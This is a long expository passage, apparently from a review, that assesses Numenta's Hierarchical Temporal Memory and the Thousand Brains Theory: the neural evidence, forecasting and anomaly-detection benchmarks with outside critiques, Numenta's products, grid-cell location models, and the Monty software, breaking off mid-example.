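Evidence that visual areas complete familiar sequences is stronger. *Evaluating the neurophysiological evidence for predictive processing as a model of perception* describes a brain-scanning study in which people repeatedly watched a dot move rapidly across a screen. Afterwards, a single flash at the starting point triggered activity in V1 along the rest of the dot's path, and this activity travelled faster than the dot had. A flash at the end point did not have this effect. Researchers have recorded the same effect from neurons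 in rodent V1 and monkey V4.

A memory of one-way transitions would behave like this, and the compression in time resembles the replay in Bouhadjar and colleagues' network. But such replay requires neurons to fire in response to a prediction alone. Neurons cannot do this in the original HTM, and in the spiking version they can only when something makes them more excitable.

### Dendrites, synapses and the hippocampus

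The theory also predicts that a cell learns on individual dendritic segments, specifically those that became active just before it fired. Hawkins and Ahmad cite an experiment that found this, but note that it was not yet widely established. *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* shows that signals from a higher visual area reach the apical dendrites of cells in V1 and engage their active responses. This supports the feedback wiring the theory assumes, but does not show that the signals carry expectations about a sequence.

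The theory also predicts that an axon should form few synapses, ideally one, on each segment. If an axon formed ten close together, a single cell could trigger the segment, which would no longer be detecting a pattern. Hebbian learning would seem to encourage such clusters, since it strengthens any synapse from a cell that fires at the right time. Hawkins and Ahmad therefore predict that some mechanism stops an axon from forming more synapses on a segment once it has one.

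The model also requires the cells in a minicolumn to fire together while they learn their shared input, and to silence one another when one of them is predictive. Hawkins and Ahmad predict that the cells switch between exciting and inhibiting each other, but they have no specific proposal for how they do this.

Hawkins and Ahmad suggest that their sequence memory may also operate in the hippocampus, but they accept that growing a synapse, which can take hours in an adult brain, is too slow for the fast learning there. They suggest that hippocampal cells might keep a large stock of silent synapses and switch them on as needed, which would require maintaining many more synapses. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* reports later work which found that Gavornik and Bear's mice need an intact hippocampus for V1 to learn the sequence at all. In HTM, a single layer of cortical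 cells learns sequences on its own, so if the finding holds, temporal memory leaves out something that V1 depends on for this kind of learning.

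## How well Hierarchical Temporal Memory did on real data

HTM learns from each input as it arrives, so Numenta looked for tasks in which the data keep changing. It concentrated on forecasting streams of numbers and detecting anomalies in them. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015) ran the main forecasting comparison in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*.

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent deep network, performed best of the methods compared with HTM. It passes an internal state from each step to the next and learns what to keep in it and what to discard. The researchers also tested ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, and two simpler networks, the echo state network and the extreme learning machine.

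### Artificial sequences

The artificial test used eight sequences built like ABCD and XBCY, but longer. Pairs of sequences shared their middle part, so the ending depended on what had come six or seven steps earlier. One random symbol from a set of 50,000 followed each sequence, and nothing marked where the next one began. The algorithms had to predict each sequence's last element.

HTM reached perfect accuracy after processing each element once. An LSTM also did so if it stored the last 9,000 elements and was retrained on them with many passes each time. Another LSTM, which was updated slightly at every step, did best at first but never became perfect. The 2016 version of the paper, *Continuous online sequence learning*, adds a time-delay network, which looks at a fixed number of past elements. It was perfect with a window of ten elements but not with five or twenty, so its user has to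 know the length of the patterns in advance, which HTM does not require.

After 10,000 elements, Cui and his colleagues swapped the endings within pairs of sequences. HTM and the LSTM that learned at every step recovered quickly. The LSTM that retrained on stored data took much longer, because that data now contained contradictory endings for the same sequence.

HTM also did better when a sequence could end in several ways. It learned all the endings whether there were two or four, while the LSTM handled two but failed with four. Cui and colleagues attribute the failure to the code they gave the LSTM, which represented each symbol as 25 numbers between −1 and 1. The average of several such codes may resemble none of them, whereas a merged SDR still matches each of its parts. The usual solution is for the network to output a probability for every possible symbol. The researchers rejected this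 because there were too many symbols, but language models now do it with vocabularies at least as large, so the failure reflects the choice of code more than a limit of recurrent networks.

HTM had two weaknesses of its own. When the researchers replaced one early element of each sequence with a random symbol, HTM's accuracy fell to about 50%, because it lost track of how the sequence had started. An LSTM trained with this noise from the beginning did slightly better. On the Reber grammar, a small set of rules for generating strings of letters, HTM got 98.4% right and the LSTM 100%. HTM had memorised example strings, which works less well the longer the strings can get.

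### New York taxis

Cui and colleagues also tested HTM on real data, forecasting New York taxi counts two and a half hours ahead. The counts were half-hourly, and Numenta later used them to test the spatial pooler. The researchers tuned the other networks by hand for this task but kept HTM's settings from the artificial test. They retrained the LSTM every week on the last 1,000, 3,000 or 6,000 readings. They measured error as the total size of the misses divided by the sum of the true counts.

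HTM and the LSTM had nearly equal errors, far lower than those of the other methods. Cui and colleagues show the errors only in a bar chart, but figures in Struye and Latré (2020), *Hierarchical Temporal Memory and Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Prediction*, work out to about 8.1% for HTM and 8.2% for the LSTM. A gap that small on one data set is no reason to prefer either. Repeating the count from 24 hours earlier gives an error of 17.8%.

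The researchers also altered the data, cutting weekday morning traffic by 20% and raising weekday night traffic by 20% from 1 April. Both models' errors jumped. HTM's fell back in about two weeks, while the LSTM's stayed high for much longer.

This is a fair demonstration of why continuous learning is useful, but it is weaker as a comparison of the two networks. There are 48 readings a day, so a store of 1,000 readings covers three weeks and a store of 6,000 covers four months. Long after the change, the LSTM with the largest store was still training mostly on the old traffic. In the earlier artificial test, an LSTM could recover quickly if it learned at every step.

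### An outside retest

Struye and Latré, at the University of Antwerp, took Numenta's published code and tried to improve both systems. They found that after each weekly retraining, Numenta's program restarted the LSTM with an empty memory and did not feed it the preceding readings, which made its next forecasts erratic. Feeding those readings back in cut the error from 8.3% to 7.5%. They then kept the network's weights between retrainings, retrained it less often, and matched its training goal to the error measure. Finally, they searched thousands of combinations of settings and gave the network the last 75 readings all at once.

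| Forecaster | Average error on taxi demand |
|---|---|
| LSTM, as Numenta ran it | 8.5% |
| HTM, as Numenta ran it | 8.2% |
| HTM with temporal memory switched off | 7.4% |
| LSTM after the repairs | 6.4% |
| LSTM after the search, given 75 readings at once | 5.4% |
| Plain network with no memory, given the same readings | 5.4% |

The first two errors are slightly higher than Numenta's because Struye and Latré also stopped both programs from using a little information from the future. The tuned LSTM beat the best version of HTM by over 30%. A smaller LSTM with an error of 5.6% finished the task in 50 seconds, while the full HTM system took 276 seconds.

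The third row of the table is the most awkward for Numenta, because HTM forecast better without temporal memory and ran almost four times faster. That version kept only the encoders, the spatial pooler and a final layer that turned the active cells into a passenger count. Numenta had trained that layer much as engineers train any neural network. Cui and colleagues credit HTM with learning in a single pass, but in their taxi test the spatial pooler had gone through the first 5,000 readings five times before forecasting began.

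Predicting taxi demand may not have required much temporal memory. Demand follows a strong daily and weekly rhythm, and every system received the time of day and day of the week along with the count. A plain network did as well as the LSTM, so the LSTM's memory did not help. The taxi data therefore cannot show that HTM's sequence memory is good, and they are poor evidence that it is bad.

When Struye and Latré withheld the time and date, HTM's error rose to almost twice that of the forecaster that repeats yesterday's count, while the LSTM still did well. They concluded that HTM cannot find a repeating pattern in the counts alone. That conclusion goes too far, because they ran the test with HTM's temporal memory switched off, which left it no way to connect one reading with an earlier one.

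Struye and Latré also tried a stream with a strong trend, the hourly number of comments on Reddit between 2007 and 2015, which grew from a few hundred to over 50,000. HTM needed only a wider range of output values, and its error was 54% of that of the repeat-yesterday method. The LSTM's error was 95% with its taxi settings, but fell to 31% when they rescaled each stretch of data separately. HTM adapts to a changing stream with little help, as Numenta promised, but an ordinary network can do better with a modest amount of work. Struye and Latré found no forecasting task for which they would choose HTM.

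### From prediction errors to alarms

Numenta's products used HTM's predictions to spot trouble in a stream, which calls for a measure of surprise. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, start with a raw anomaly score:

s = 1 − (active bits that HTM had predicted) / (all active bits)

If an input activates 40 minicolumns and HTM had predicted 30 of them, the anomaly score is 0.25. A fully predicted input scores 0, and a completely unexpected one scores 1. If HTM had predicted two different readings at once, either of them scores 0.

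An alarm based on this score alone would ring constantly on noisy data. Ahmad and Purdy give the example of the response times of a busy website, which jump now and then for no important reason. They therefore look at whether HTM is being surprised more than usual. The program keeps the last 8,000 raw scores and calculates their mean μ and standard deviation σ. It also keeps the average m of the last ten. The anomaly likelihood is

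L = 1 − Q((m − μ) / σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a value from a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations above the mean. The program raises an alarm when L reaches 0.99999, which happens when the recent average is about 4.3 standard deviations above the long-run mean.

Suppose the scores on a noisy stream average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one of the last ten readings scores 1, the recent average rises to 0.19, which is less than one standard deviation above normal, and no alarm goes off. If five of the ten score 1, the average is 0.55 and the alarm goes off. On a very predictable stream, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.02, a single reading with a score of 1 is enough to set off the alarm.

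Ahmad and Purdy admit that the bell curve is a rough assumption, because anomaly scores often do not follow one. They also claim that a stream that turns from random to predictable will set off an alarm, but under their formula it will not, because a fall in the average score lowers L. The method works with any predictor that produces a score for each reading, not just HTM, so a detector's success may owe as much to this second step as to the model of the cortex.

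For a system with many sensors, Ahmad and Purdy smooth the Q values of separate models over time, so that problems a few minutes apart still count together, and then multiply them. In February 2016, two measures related to Comcast shares were both behaving oddly. Neither was odd enough to trigger an alarm alone, but the combined measure triggered one.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Numenta built its own test to compare anomaly detectors. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes 58 files with about 365,000 readings in total. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) breaks them down into 17 files from Amazon cloud servers, ten counts of Twitter mentions, seven from road sensors, six from online advertising, seven with anomalies of known cause, and eleven artificial ones. People marked the anomalies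 by hand under written rules, and a program combined their labels.

A detector must use one group of settings for every file and cannot look ahead. It has the first 15% of each file to learn from without being scored. Around each labelled anomaly, the benchmark places a window, and a file's windows together cover 10% of its length. Only the first detection in a window counts, and it earns more the earlier it comes:

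score = 2 / (1 + e^(5y)) − 1

Here y is the detection's position, negative inside the window and zero at its right-hand edge. Detections after the window get a negative score, which falls with distance to −1. In the standard version, the benchmark then multiplies the penalty for false alarms by 0.11. A detector that catches one anomaly early and raises three false alarms still scores 0.69 out of a possible 1. The benchmark rescales the final result so that a detector that flags nothing gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

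HTM scored 64.7, compared with 47.1 for a detector from Twitter and 35.7 for Skyline, which the online marketplace Etsy developed to monitor its website. In a rerun the following year, HTM scored 65.3, compared with 17.7 for a statistical method that looks for change points and 15.0 for a simple sliding threshold. In the first test, HTM flagged 387 readings, Twitter's detector 612, and Skyline 1,161. HTM also scored highest on versions of the score that weight false alarms or missed anomalies more heavily.

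One file records the temperature of a large industrial machine that eventually failed. Only HTM detected a subtle change in the pattern before the failure, although each reading was within the normal range. On another file, it raised the alarm three hours before the other methods. But when a server's workload shifted to a new level, Skyline adapted fastest.

Numenta chose the benchmark's data and wrote its scoring rules, and its own detector came first. The rules reward early detection, continuous learning and working without tuning for each file, which are reasonable goals but also the ones HTM was designed for. The benchmark also sets each detector's alarm threshold to the value that gives it the best score on the same files used for scoring. This raises every detector's score, and it is why a detector that produces random numbers scored 16.8 in the first test instead of about zero. Even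 so, HTM's lead of more than 17 points over the runner-up is hard to explain by threshold-setting alone.

### Trivial files and missing labels

Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined Numenta's files along with popular collections from Yahoo, NASA and others, and concluded that researchers should abandon them all. They write that most of Numenta's files are trivial, meaning that one line of code using only basic operations, such as averages and differences, can pick out the anomaly.

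They counted how many files one-line programs could solve only for Yahoo's collection, where the programs solved 316 of 367. For Numenta's, they give examples and a general judgement. They also chose the numbers in the Yahoo programs separately for each file, knowing the answers, which Numenta's rules forbid. If one simple rule worked for all 58 of Numenta's files, the sliding threshold should have scored far higher than 15. The criticism that the benchmark is trivial therefore applies more to researchers who tune a detector to each file than to the benchmark as Numenta runs it.

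Wu and Keogh's complaint about labels is harder to answer. The benchmark includes New York taxi counts with five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh point out that the anomaly on marathon day came from the clocks changing. They also found at least seven other events that equally deserved labels, including Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found all of these but missed the official five would score terribly despite working well. Lavin and Ahmad had argued that their gradual scoring keeps small labelling errors from mattering much, but this only helps when a label is slightly out of place, not when it is missing.

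Researchers have since split over whether to use Numenta's files. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* still uses them, while *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeats Wu and Keogh's objection to them. *PaAno* (2026), which introduces a new detector, uses TSB-AD, a 2024 benchmark with corrected labels and scores that do not depend on choosing a threshold. HTM does not seem to have a published result on TSB-AD, so its standing in anomaly detection still depends largely on a benchmark that Numenta designed more than ten years ago.

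Researchers still use HTM. *Cloud Failure Prediction with Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2021) applied the anomaly likelihood to the health of cloud services, and *A Hybrid Framework for Real-Time Data Drift and Anomaly Identification* (2025) combines HTM with statistical tests to detect when a system's input data have changed. But applying HTM does not show that it beats the alternatives.

### Grok, HTM for Stocks and NuPIC

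Numenta first sold HTM as a general forecasting and monitoring service for companies, under the name Grok. Customers had proposed using it for equipment maintenance, power management and web advertising, among other things, according to a company newsletter that Matt Taylor, who looked after Numenta's open-source community, shared with its members. Numenta then narrowed Grok to monitoring computer systems. HTM suited this work because server data arrive constantly and nobody has time to tune a model for each machine. Ahmad and Purdy estimated that one powerful server could run about 5,000 models if each received a reading every five minutes.

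Another product, HTM for Stocks, monitored share prices, trading volumes and Twitter activity. Ahmad and Purdy show it flagging a burst of tweets about a dividend cut before the market opened and the share price fell, but they do not report how often such alerts were useful.

Numenta later stopped supporting these products. In *Dear Team*, Tang asked on the company's forum whether Grok was open source and was told that the code for Grok, HTM for Stocks and a tool called HTM Studio was public but unsupported. Avik Technologies had taken a copy of Grok under a commercial licence and developed it separately. Its product continues as Grokstream, whose *A Machine Learning Guide to HTM* still presents the algorithm to customers.

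The code behind all of this was the open-source Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing (NuPIC). It was popular for a research project, with more than 6,300 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 2017, Numenta released version 1.0 and limited further work to basic maintenance. On the forum, educob, in *[OPINION] Nupic is an abandoned project* accused the company of wanting businesses to use HTM but not researchers. The reply was that HTM needed more research and that Numenta was focusing on that. Volunteers continued developing their own version, *htm.core*, which the 2025 drift-detection study uses.

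Numenta has since archived its NuPIC code, so the public can read it but no longer contribute. The company now uses the name for a commercial product that runs AI models on ordinary processors, part of its later work on deep networks.

### Images, language and the missing hierarchy

Every success described here involved a stream of single numbers or symbols. Cui and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested HTM on speech or video, and they suspected that other methods, perhaps deep networks, would have to prepare such data first. The 2010 algorithms never competed with the leading systems at recognising images or handling language. Part of the reason is that HTM relies on encoders, which people must design to reflect what makes two inputs alike, and nobody can write down what makes two photographs of a dog alike. Deep networks learn this from examples.

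The hierarchy in HTM's name is also largely untested. Zeta 1 had one, but Cui and colleagues simulated a single region and ignored feedback from higher ones, and the forecasting and monitoring systems built on the 2010 algorithms mostly did the same. Cui and colleagues proposed that a hierarchy could fix HTM's trouble with noise inside a sequence, but they did not build one. A higher region working over longer stretches of time would be little affected by one wrong element and could signal to the lower region which sequence it was in.

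## The Thousand Brains Theory of learning objects through movement

HTM learned from whatever data arrived and could not influence what came next. Animals, by contrast, change much of what they sense by moving. The eyes jump to a new point several times a second, changing the image on the retina each time. Someone exploring a cup by touch chooses where the finger goes next. If the cortex works by prediction, it has to predict the results of the animal's own movements.

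Temporal memory could treat a series of touches as a sequence, but it would have to learn far too many sequences. A finger can visit ten points on a cup in more than 3.6 million orders, and learning one order helps little with the others. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning...*, proposed that the cortex instead stores where each feature is on the object. The Thousand Brains Theory grew out of this idea.

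### A feature and its location

Someone who reaches into a black box and feels an object with one fingertip can rarely identify it from a single touch. After a few touches they recognise a coffee cup, and can then predict what the finger will feel wherever it moves next. To make that prediction, the patch of cortex that serves the fingertip needs to represent where on the cup the finger will land. The finger's position relative to the body is not enough, because the cup could be anywhere and turned any way. Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui concluded that every cortical column has a location signal, which gives the position of the column's patch of skin or retina in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object. They inferred this signal from the argument about prediction, and nobody had observed it.

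Their simulated column has two layers of HTM neurons. The input layer has 150 minicolumns of 16 cells each and works much like temporal memory. Each feature the finger feels activates ten minicolumns. The location signal determines which cells in those minicolumns fire, whereas in temporal memory the previous input does. An edge at the rim of the cup and the same edge at its base therefore activate the same minicolumns but different cells.

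The output layer has 4,096 cells, and a set of 40 of them represents an object. While the column learns the object, the same 40 cells stay active as the finger moves and strengthen their connections from each feature-and-location code in turn. The column therefore stores an object as a set of features at locations, as computer-aided design software does.

A column recognizes an object by eliminating alternatives. Suppose it has learned a cube and a wedge that have one feature in the same place. When the finger touches that feature, the output cells for both objects become active, and their feedback makes the input layer predict all the features of both. If the next touch finds a feature that only the cube has, the wedge's cells lose their support and stop firing. When the finger returns to the shared feature, the column still recognizes only the cube, because the active output cells help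 to keep one another active.

### Voting between columns

Someone who grasps the cup with five fingers often recognises it immediately. All five fingers are touching the same cup, so in the model long sideways connections link the output cells that represent it in different columns. These connections form by Hebbian learning when the columns sense an object together. Linking the columns' input layers would make little sense, because each finger feels a different feature in a different place.

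If the evidence in one column fits a cup or a bowl, and the evidence in another fits a cup or a can, the cells for the cup receive support from both columns and suppress the cells for other objects. Numenta calls this process voting. It can also link columns for sight with columns for touch, since both can represent the same cup. The votes carry only the identity of the object, so the model ignores how far apart the fingers are, which is another useful clue.

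Hawkins and colleagues trained the network on up to 500 artificial objects, each with ten features drawn from a pool of 5 to 30. Objects shared so many features that a single column could not identify one from a single touch. In one example, one column needed 11 touches and three columns needed four. With enough columns, one touch was enough. A single column recognised every object until it had learned about 400, and adding columns raised this limit only slightly, so voting between columns mainly speeds up recognition.

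They also compared the single column with an ideal observer, a program that stores every object exactly and eliminates candidates perfectly. The column did nearly as well. An ideal observer without location information needed many more touches and could not tell apart objects that had the same features in different arrangements.

These results show that the mechanism works if each column has the location signal, which the program supplied. A person reaching into a box has to work out both what the object is and where on it the finger is, but the network only had to identify the object.

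### How grid cells keep track of place

Numenta's researchers looked for a mechanism that could compute the location signal and found one in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. It contains grid cells. *Network mechanisms of grid cells* (Moser, Moser and Roudi, 2014) describes them as neurons whose firing locations form a repeating triangular pattern across the whole space an animal moves through. Grid cells keep updating when a rat walks in the dark, so they must use signals about the rat's own movement. Using these signals to keep track of location is called path integration.

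One grid cell cannot show where the rat is, because it fires in many places. Cells with the same spacing and orientation form a module, and the module's activity pattern also repeats from place to place. But the combined activity of several modules can specify a place. On a straight track, if one module's pattern repeats every 30 centimetres and another's every 50, the combined pattern repeats only every 150. Ten modules that each distinguish 20 positions could represent 20¹⁰ places, or about ten trillion.

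A module's phase is the rat's position within one repeat of the pattern, from 0 to 1. On a straight track, movement updates it like this:

new phase = (old phase + distance moved / spacing) mod 1

Here "mod 1" means dropping the whole number. If the spacing is 40 centimetres and the phase is 0.9, a move of 10 centimetres gives 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, so the new phase is 0.15. In two dimensions, a matrix that combines the module's spacing and orientation replaces division by the spacing. The rule is the same everywhere, so it also works in places the rat has never visited. Each module starts at a different phase in a new room, which makes the codes for that room's locations almost certainly unique, so a complete code identifies both the room and the place within it.

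### A model of the cup in every column

*A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues, 2019) proposes that every column in the neocortex has neurons that work like grid cells. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex represent the body's position in a room, and the cells in a column would represent the position of a fingertip or a patch of retina relative to an object. Part of the argument is that grid cells are complicated and older than the neocortex, so evolution probably reused them instead of inventing a second mechanism. Hawkins and colleagues expect to find the new cells in layer 6, which receives signals about movement. Layer 6 supplies about 45% of the synapses on cells in layer 4, the main input layer, while signals from the senses supply less than 10%.

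In this theory, the brain has hundreds or thousands of partial models of a coffee cup, some learned by sight and some by touch, rather than one complete model. These partial models reach agreement by voting, which is why Hawkins calls it the Thousand Brains Theory.

In *Locations in the Neocortex* (2019), Lewis, Purdy and colleagues simulated a column that computes its own location signal. At the first touch, the column activates every location where it has felt that feature before, on any object. When the finger moves, each module shifts all these candidates by the same movement, and the column uses the shifted locations to predict what the finger should feel. The next touch eliminates the candidates whose predictions fail. Because each location code belongs to one object, the last remaining candidate identifies both the object and the finger's position on it.

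Each test object had ten features placed on a four-by-four grid. With 100 objects built from ten kinds of feature, an ideal observer could identify an object after three or four touches. The simulated column matched the ideal observer when it had ten modules of 1,600 cells each. With 900 cells per module it was slower but always succeeded, and with 729 it often failed.

This mechanism needs many neurons. At 100,000 neurons per square millimetre, a column half a millimetre across has about 20,000 neurons in all its layers, and the best version used 16,000 for location alone. But the task was deliberately hard, and the number of objects a column can learn rises in proportion to the number of different features, so a column that extracted richer features would need fewer cells.

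The simulated objects were also flat and always faced the same way. *Orientation Invariant Sensorimotor Object Recognition Using Cortical Grid Cells* (Roux and van den Heever, 2022) adds cells for orientation so that the network can recognise rotated objects. A harder problem is that each module has to hold several candidate locations at once. In a leading model of real grid cells, the network always settles on one location, so it would lose the other candidates. Lewis and colleagues avoided the problem by storing the candidates as a list, and it is still unclear how neurons could do the same.

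### From cups to mathematics

Hawkins also applies the theory to abstract thought. If the whole neocortex runs one algorithm, and that algorithm stores things by location, then language and mathematics must also use reference frames. A "movement" could be a mathematical operation that turns one expression into another, and thinking would mean moving through these reference frames. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that the theory covers everything from objects in the hand to concepts of society and mathematics.

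The claim that all knowledge is spatial is the least supported step in the theory. It depends on the neocortex being uniform, and the evidence for that is weakest outside the sensory areas. A fingertip's reference frame has obvious dimensions, but it is unclear what the dimensions of a space of equations would be. Hawkins and colleagues say that a column has to discover the right dimensions and movements for each subject, but they don't explain how. In 2017, Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui pointed out that people memorise a list more easily when they attach each item to a place. That shows spatial memory can help people remember other material, but not that all knowledge is spatial.

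Some evidence comes from brain scans, in which researchers have reported grid-like patterns of activity in human prefrontal and parietal cortex. In some cases, these patterns appeared while people used conceptual knowledge or reasoned about social hierarchies, so a grid-like code may not be limited to physical space. But a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so it cannot show that each column has its own reference frame.

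### Looking for grid cells in the neocortex

The most direct evidence comes from rats. Long and Zhang (2021), in *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, recorded 2,025 neurons in the primary touch area of eight rats as they looked for food in a box. They classified 72 (3.55%) as grid cells, well above the roughly 20 (1%) that their threshold would let through by chance. They found similar cells in two more rats whose whiskers they had trimmed.

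These cells tracked the rat's position in the box, as entorhinal grid cells do. The theory requires cells that track where a paw or whisker is on an object, and the experiment did not test for them. *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?* calls the findings preliminary and notes that some of the cells might be responding to what the rat saw or felt. Other researchers seem unconvinced or unaware of the result. A 2024 review, *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, says nobody has recorded grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex in rodents.

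A more relevant 2025 scanning study found grid-like responses in human parietal cortex to the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0*, consider this exactly what the theory predicts, but they acknowledge that there is still "no conclusive evidence" that all columns have such reference frames or that grid cells in layer 6 provide them. They give good reasons why the evidence is hard to get. Experimenters would have to record from many cells in a deep layer while an awake animal explored a familiar object, and grid cells that represent three-dimensional space don't fire in a neat grid. These difficulties would also make it easy to explain away an experiment that found nothing.

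The three also say that the theory could survive without grid cells if some other mechanism provided the reference frames. Its essential claim is that columns represent locations on objects. The best evidence for this may be border ownership cells in the early visual regions V1 and V2, which respond to an edge only when it is in a particular place on an object. They respond too quickly for feedback from higher regions to be the whole explanation. Their responses show that early visual cortex is sensitive to the layout of objects, though that is far less than a complete model of a cup.

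### From a hierarchy to a heterarchy

In 2004, Hawkins thought that only the top regions of the hierarchy recognised whole objects such as faces, and George and Hawkins built the first HTM on the same principle. *Brain-AI convergence*, published in 2026, still describes the visual cortex as detecting edges at the bottom and faces higher up. In the Thousand Brains Theory, regions at every level recognise whole objects. A column in V1 could recognise a small printed letter, but a large one would spread over too many V1 columns, so a higher region would have to recognise it.

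If every region can recognise whole objects, the purpose of the hierarchy is no longer obvious. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay address this in the 2025 paper, which first appeared as *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?* and took its present title in a revision of August 2026. They call the neocortex a heterarchy, meaning that its regions work in parallel as well as in sequence. They have good anatomical reasons to doubt a strict hierarchy. V2 receives signals from the eye through the thalamus as well as through V1. The primary areas for sight, hearing and touch connect directly to one another in both directions. As far as anyone knows, every column also sends output to parts of the brain that control movement.

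They propose that the hierarchical connections represent how objects contain other objects. For a cup with a logo on it, a column in a lower region recognises the logo, while a column in a higher region, which receives input from the same spot, recognises the cup. The lower column sends the logo's identity to the higher column, which stores it as a feature at that location on the cup. The feedback goes further than in Hawkins's earlier theories, because it predicts both the object the lower column should find and the location on that object.

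The columns learn this relationship one location at a time. In 2019, Hawkins and his colleagues suggested a simpler method, in which a new type of neuron, the displacement cell, would store a single offset between cup and logo. But people quickly learn a logo that bends in the middle or grows larger towards one end, and no single combination of offset, rotation and scale can describe such a logo. Two regions are also enough to represent deeply nested objects, because they can represent a dog and its head, and a moment later the head and one of its eyes.

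The other main proposal concerns the thalamus. If you tilt your head by 20 degrees while reading, the image of the text turns on your retina, but you can still read it easily. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay suggest that relay cells in the thalamus rotate the signals to match the object's reference frame before they reach the cortex. Each relay cell would have connections from several cells in the retina but pass on the signal from only one at a time, selected by feedback from layer 6. The thalamus would rotate movement signals in the same way.

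Other researchers have found that several retinal cells do connect to single relay cells in mice. In monkeys, some V1 neurons kept responding to the same edge when experimenters tilted the animal. Hawkins and colleagues take this to mean that the correction for tilt happens before the cortex, but the recordings came from V1, so V1 could be making the correction itself. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* instead describes the thalamus as a shared space where columns combine their models, and calls the subject unsettled.

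### What would test it

Researchers could test the proposal in several ways, such as by recording from two neighbouring regions while an animal attends to one part of a familiar object. The theory predicts that the lower region will represent the part and the higher one the whole at the same time. Researchers have already detected information about complex objects in low-level sensory areas, but many attribute it to feedback from higher regions. A convincing test would have to show that the lower region can recognise the object without that feedback.

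Rotating a familiar object would be a clearer test. Neuroscientists usually assume that a V1 cell's preferred orientation is relative to the retina. If so, turning the object should stop the cell from responding to its edge. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay predict that a border ownership cell will keep firing, because it prefers an orientation relative to the object. The same cell should stop firing when a plain pattern of stripes is rotated instead. An earlier study found some support for this, but it used squares, which look the same after a quarter turn.

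Anatomists could check two more predictions. The precise feedback connections in layer 6 should link only columns whose patches of skin or retina overlap. Most relay cells in the thalamus should have several strong inputs and some way of enabling one at a time, which is not how neurons normally behave.

Nobody has yet simulated how columns would learn objects made of other objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes how Monty, the software version of the theory, already has the flexible connections. Monty also rotates incoming signals to match its models of objects, but it does so without simulating neurons.

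## Monty, a version built without simulated neurons

The simulations behind the Thousand Brains Theory used HTM neurons to recognise made-up objects on small grids. Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, contains no simulated neurons and recognises three-dimensional objects such as mugs, hammers and bananas. In their 2024 white paper, Monty's developers allowed engineering solutions to replace biological ones. They saw no need to simulate spikes, and they stored each object as an explicit three-dimensional graph, a set of points with coordinates and features.

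Leaving out the neurons removes some of the theory's hardest problems. Monty represents a location with three coordinates instead of thousands of cells, and it can keep several candidate locations in a list. The developers also dropped sparse distributed representations, minicolumns and permanences, but they kept reference frames, voting and learning through movement. Monty can therefore show whether these principles are useful to an engineer, but it can't show that neurons could carry them out.

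### The parts and the messages between them

Monty consists of sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. In Leadholm and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a sensor module receives 64-by-64-pixel images from a simulated camera that records depth and colour. Each image covers a small patch of an object's surface. The module reduces the image to a description of its central point, giving the point's location, the directions in which the surface faces and bends there, and optional features such as colour and how sharply the surface curves. To save computing, it can also send a new description only when the features have changed by more than a set amount.

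A learning module is the software counterpart of a cortical column. It stores models of objects, uses them to recognise what the sensor is on, and can request a movement. The motor system turns these requests into commands for an agent, which is a set of sensors that move together. The "distant" agent pivots from a fixed position, like an eye. The "surface" agent stays close to the object and follows prominent curves such as the rim of a mug, as a fingertip would, but unlike a fingertip it can also detect colour.

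All of Monty's parts exchange messages in one format, the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Each message contains a pose (a location and an orientation in a coordinate system shared by the whole body) and may also contain features. A sensor module sends the pose and colour of a patch of surface. A learning module sends an object's pose, with the object's identity as the feature. Requests for movement have the same form, since they specify where a sensor should be and which way it should point.

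Because the format is shared, a learning module can process input in the same way whether it comes from any kind of sensor or from another learning module. An engineer could add a touch sensor by writing a new sensor module, without changing anything else. In principle, modules for sight and touch could also vote with each other, but Leadholm and colleagues left that for later work.

### How a learning module builds a model

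When Monty meets a new object, the learning module creates an empty reference frame for it. The sensor moves over the surface, and the module updates its location on the object after each movement:

new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

R is the object's rotation relative to the body, and R⁻¹ undoes it, so that the movement is expressed in the object's own coordinates. If a mug is upside down and the sensor moves 2 centimetres up, the location moves 2 centimetres towards the mug's base. Updating a location from movement in this way is called path integration.

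At each location the module stores the orientation of the surface and the other features it has just received. It needs only one exposure to store a point, and storing a new point doesn't change the old ones. Leadholm and colleagues call this the simplest possible form of Hebbian learning. To keep the models small, the module skips points that are nearly the same as ones it already has.

In the published experiments, the program gives the learning module each object's name and exact rotation during learning, so the module does not work out R itself. Each object appears in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube, and the supplied rotation lets Monty fit all 14 views into one reference frame.

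### Telling a mug from a soup can

To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a list of hypotheses, each combining an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an evidence score. Suppose it has learned a mug and a plain soup can, both 10 centimetres tall and 8 across, and the mug's handle sticks out 3 centimetres. The sensor lands on a smooth, upright, curved wall.

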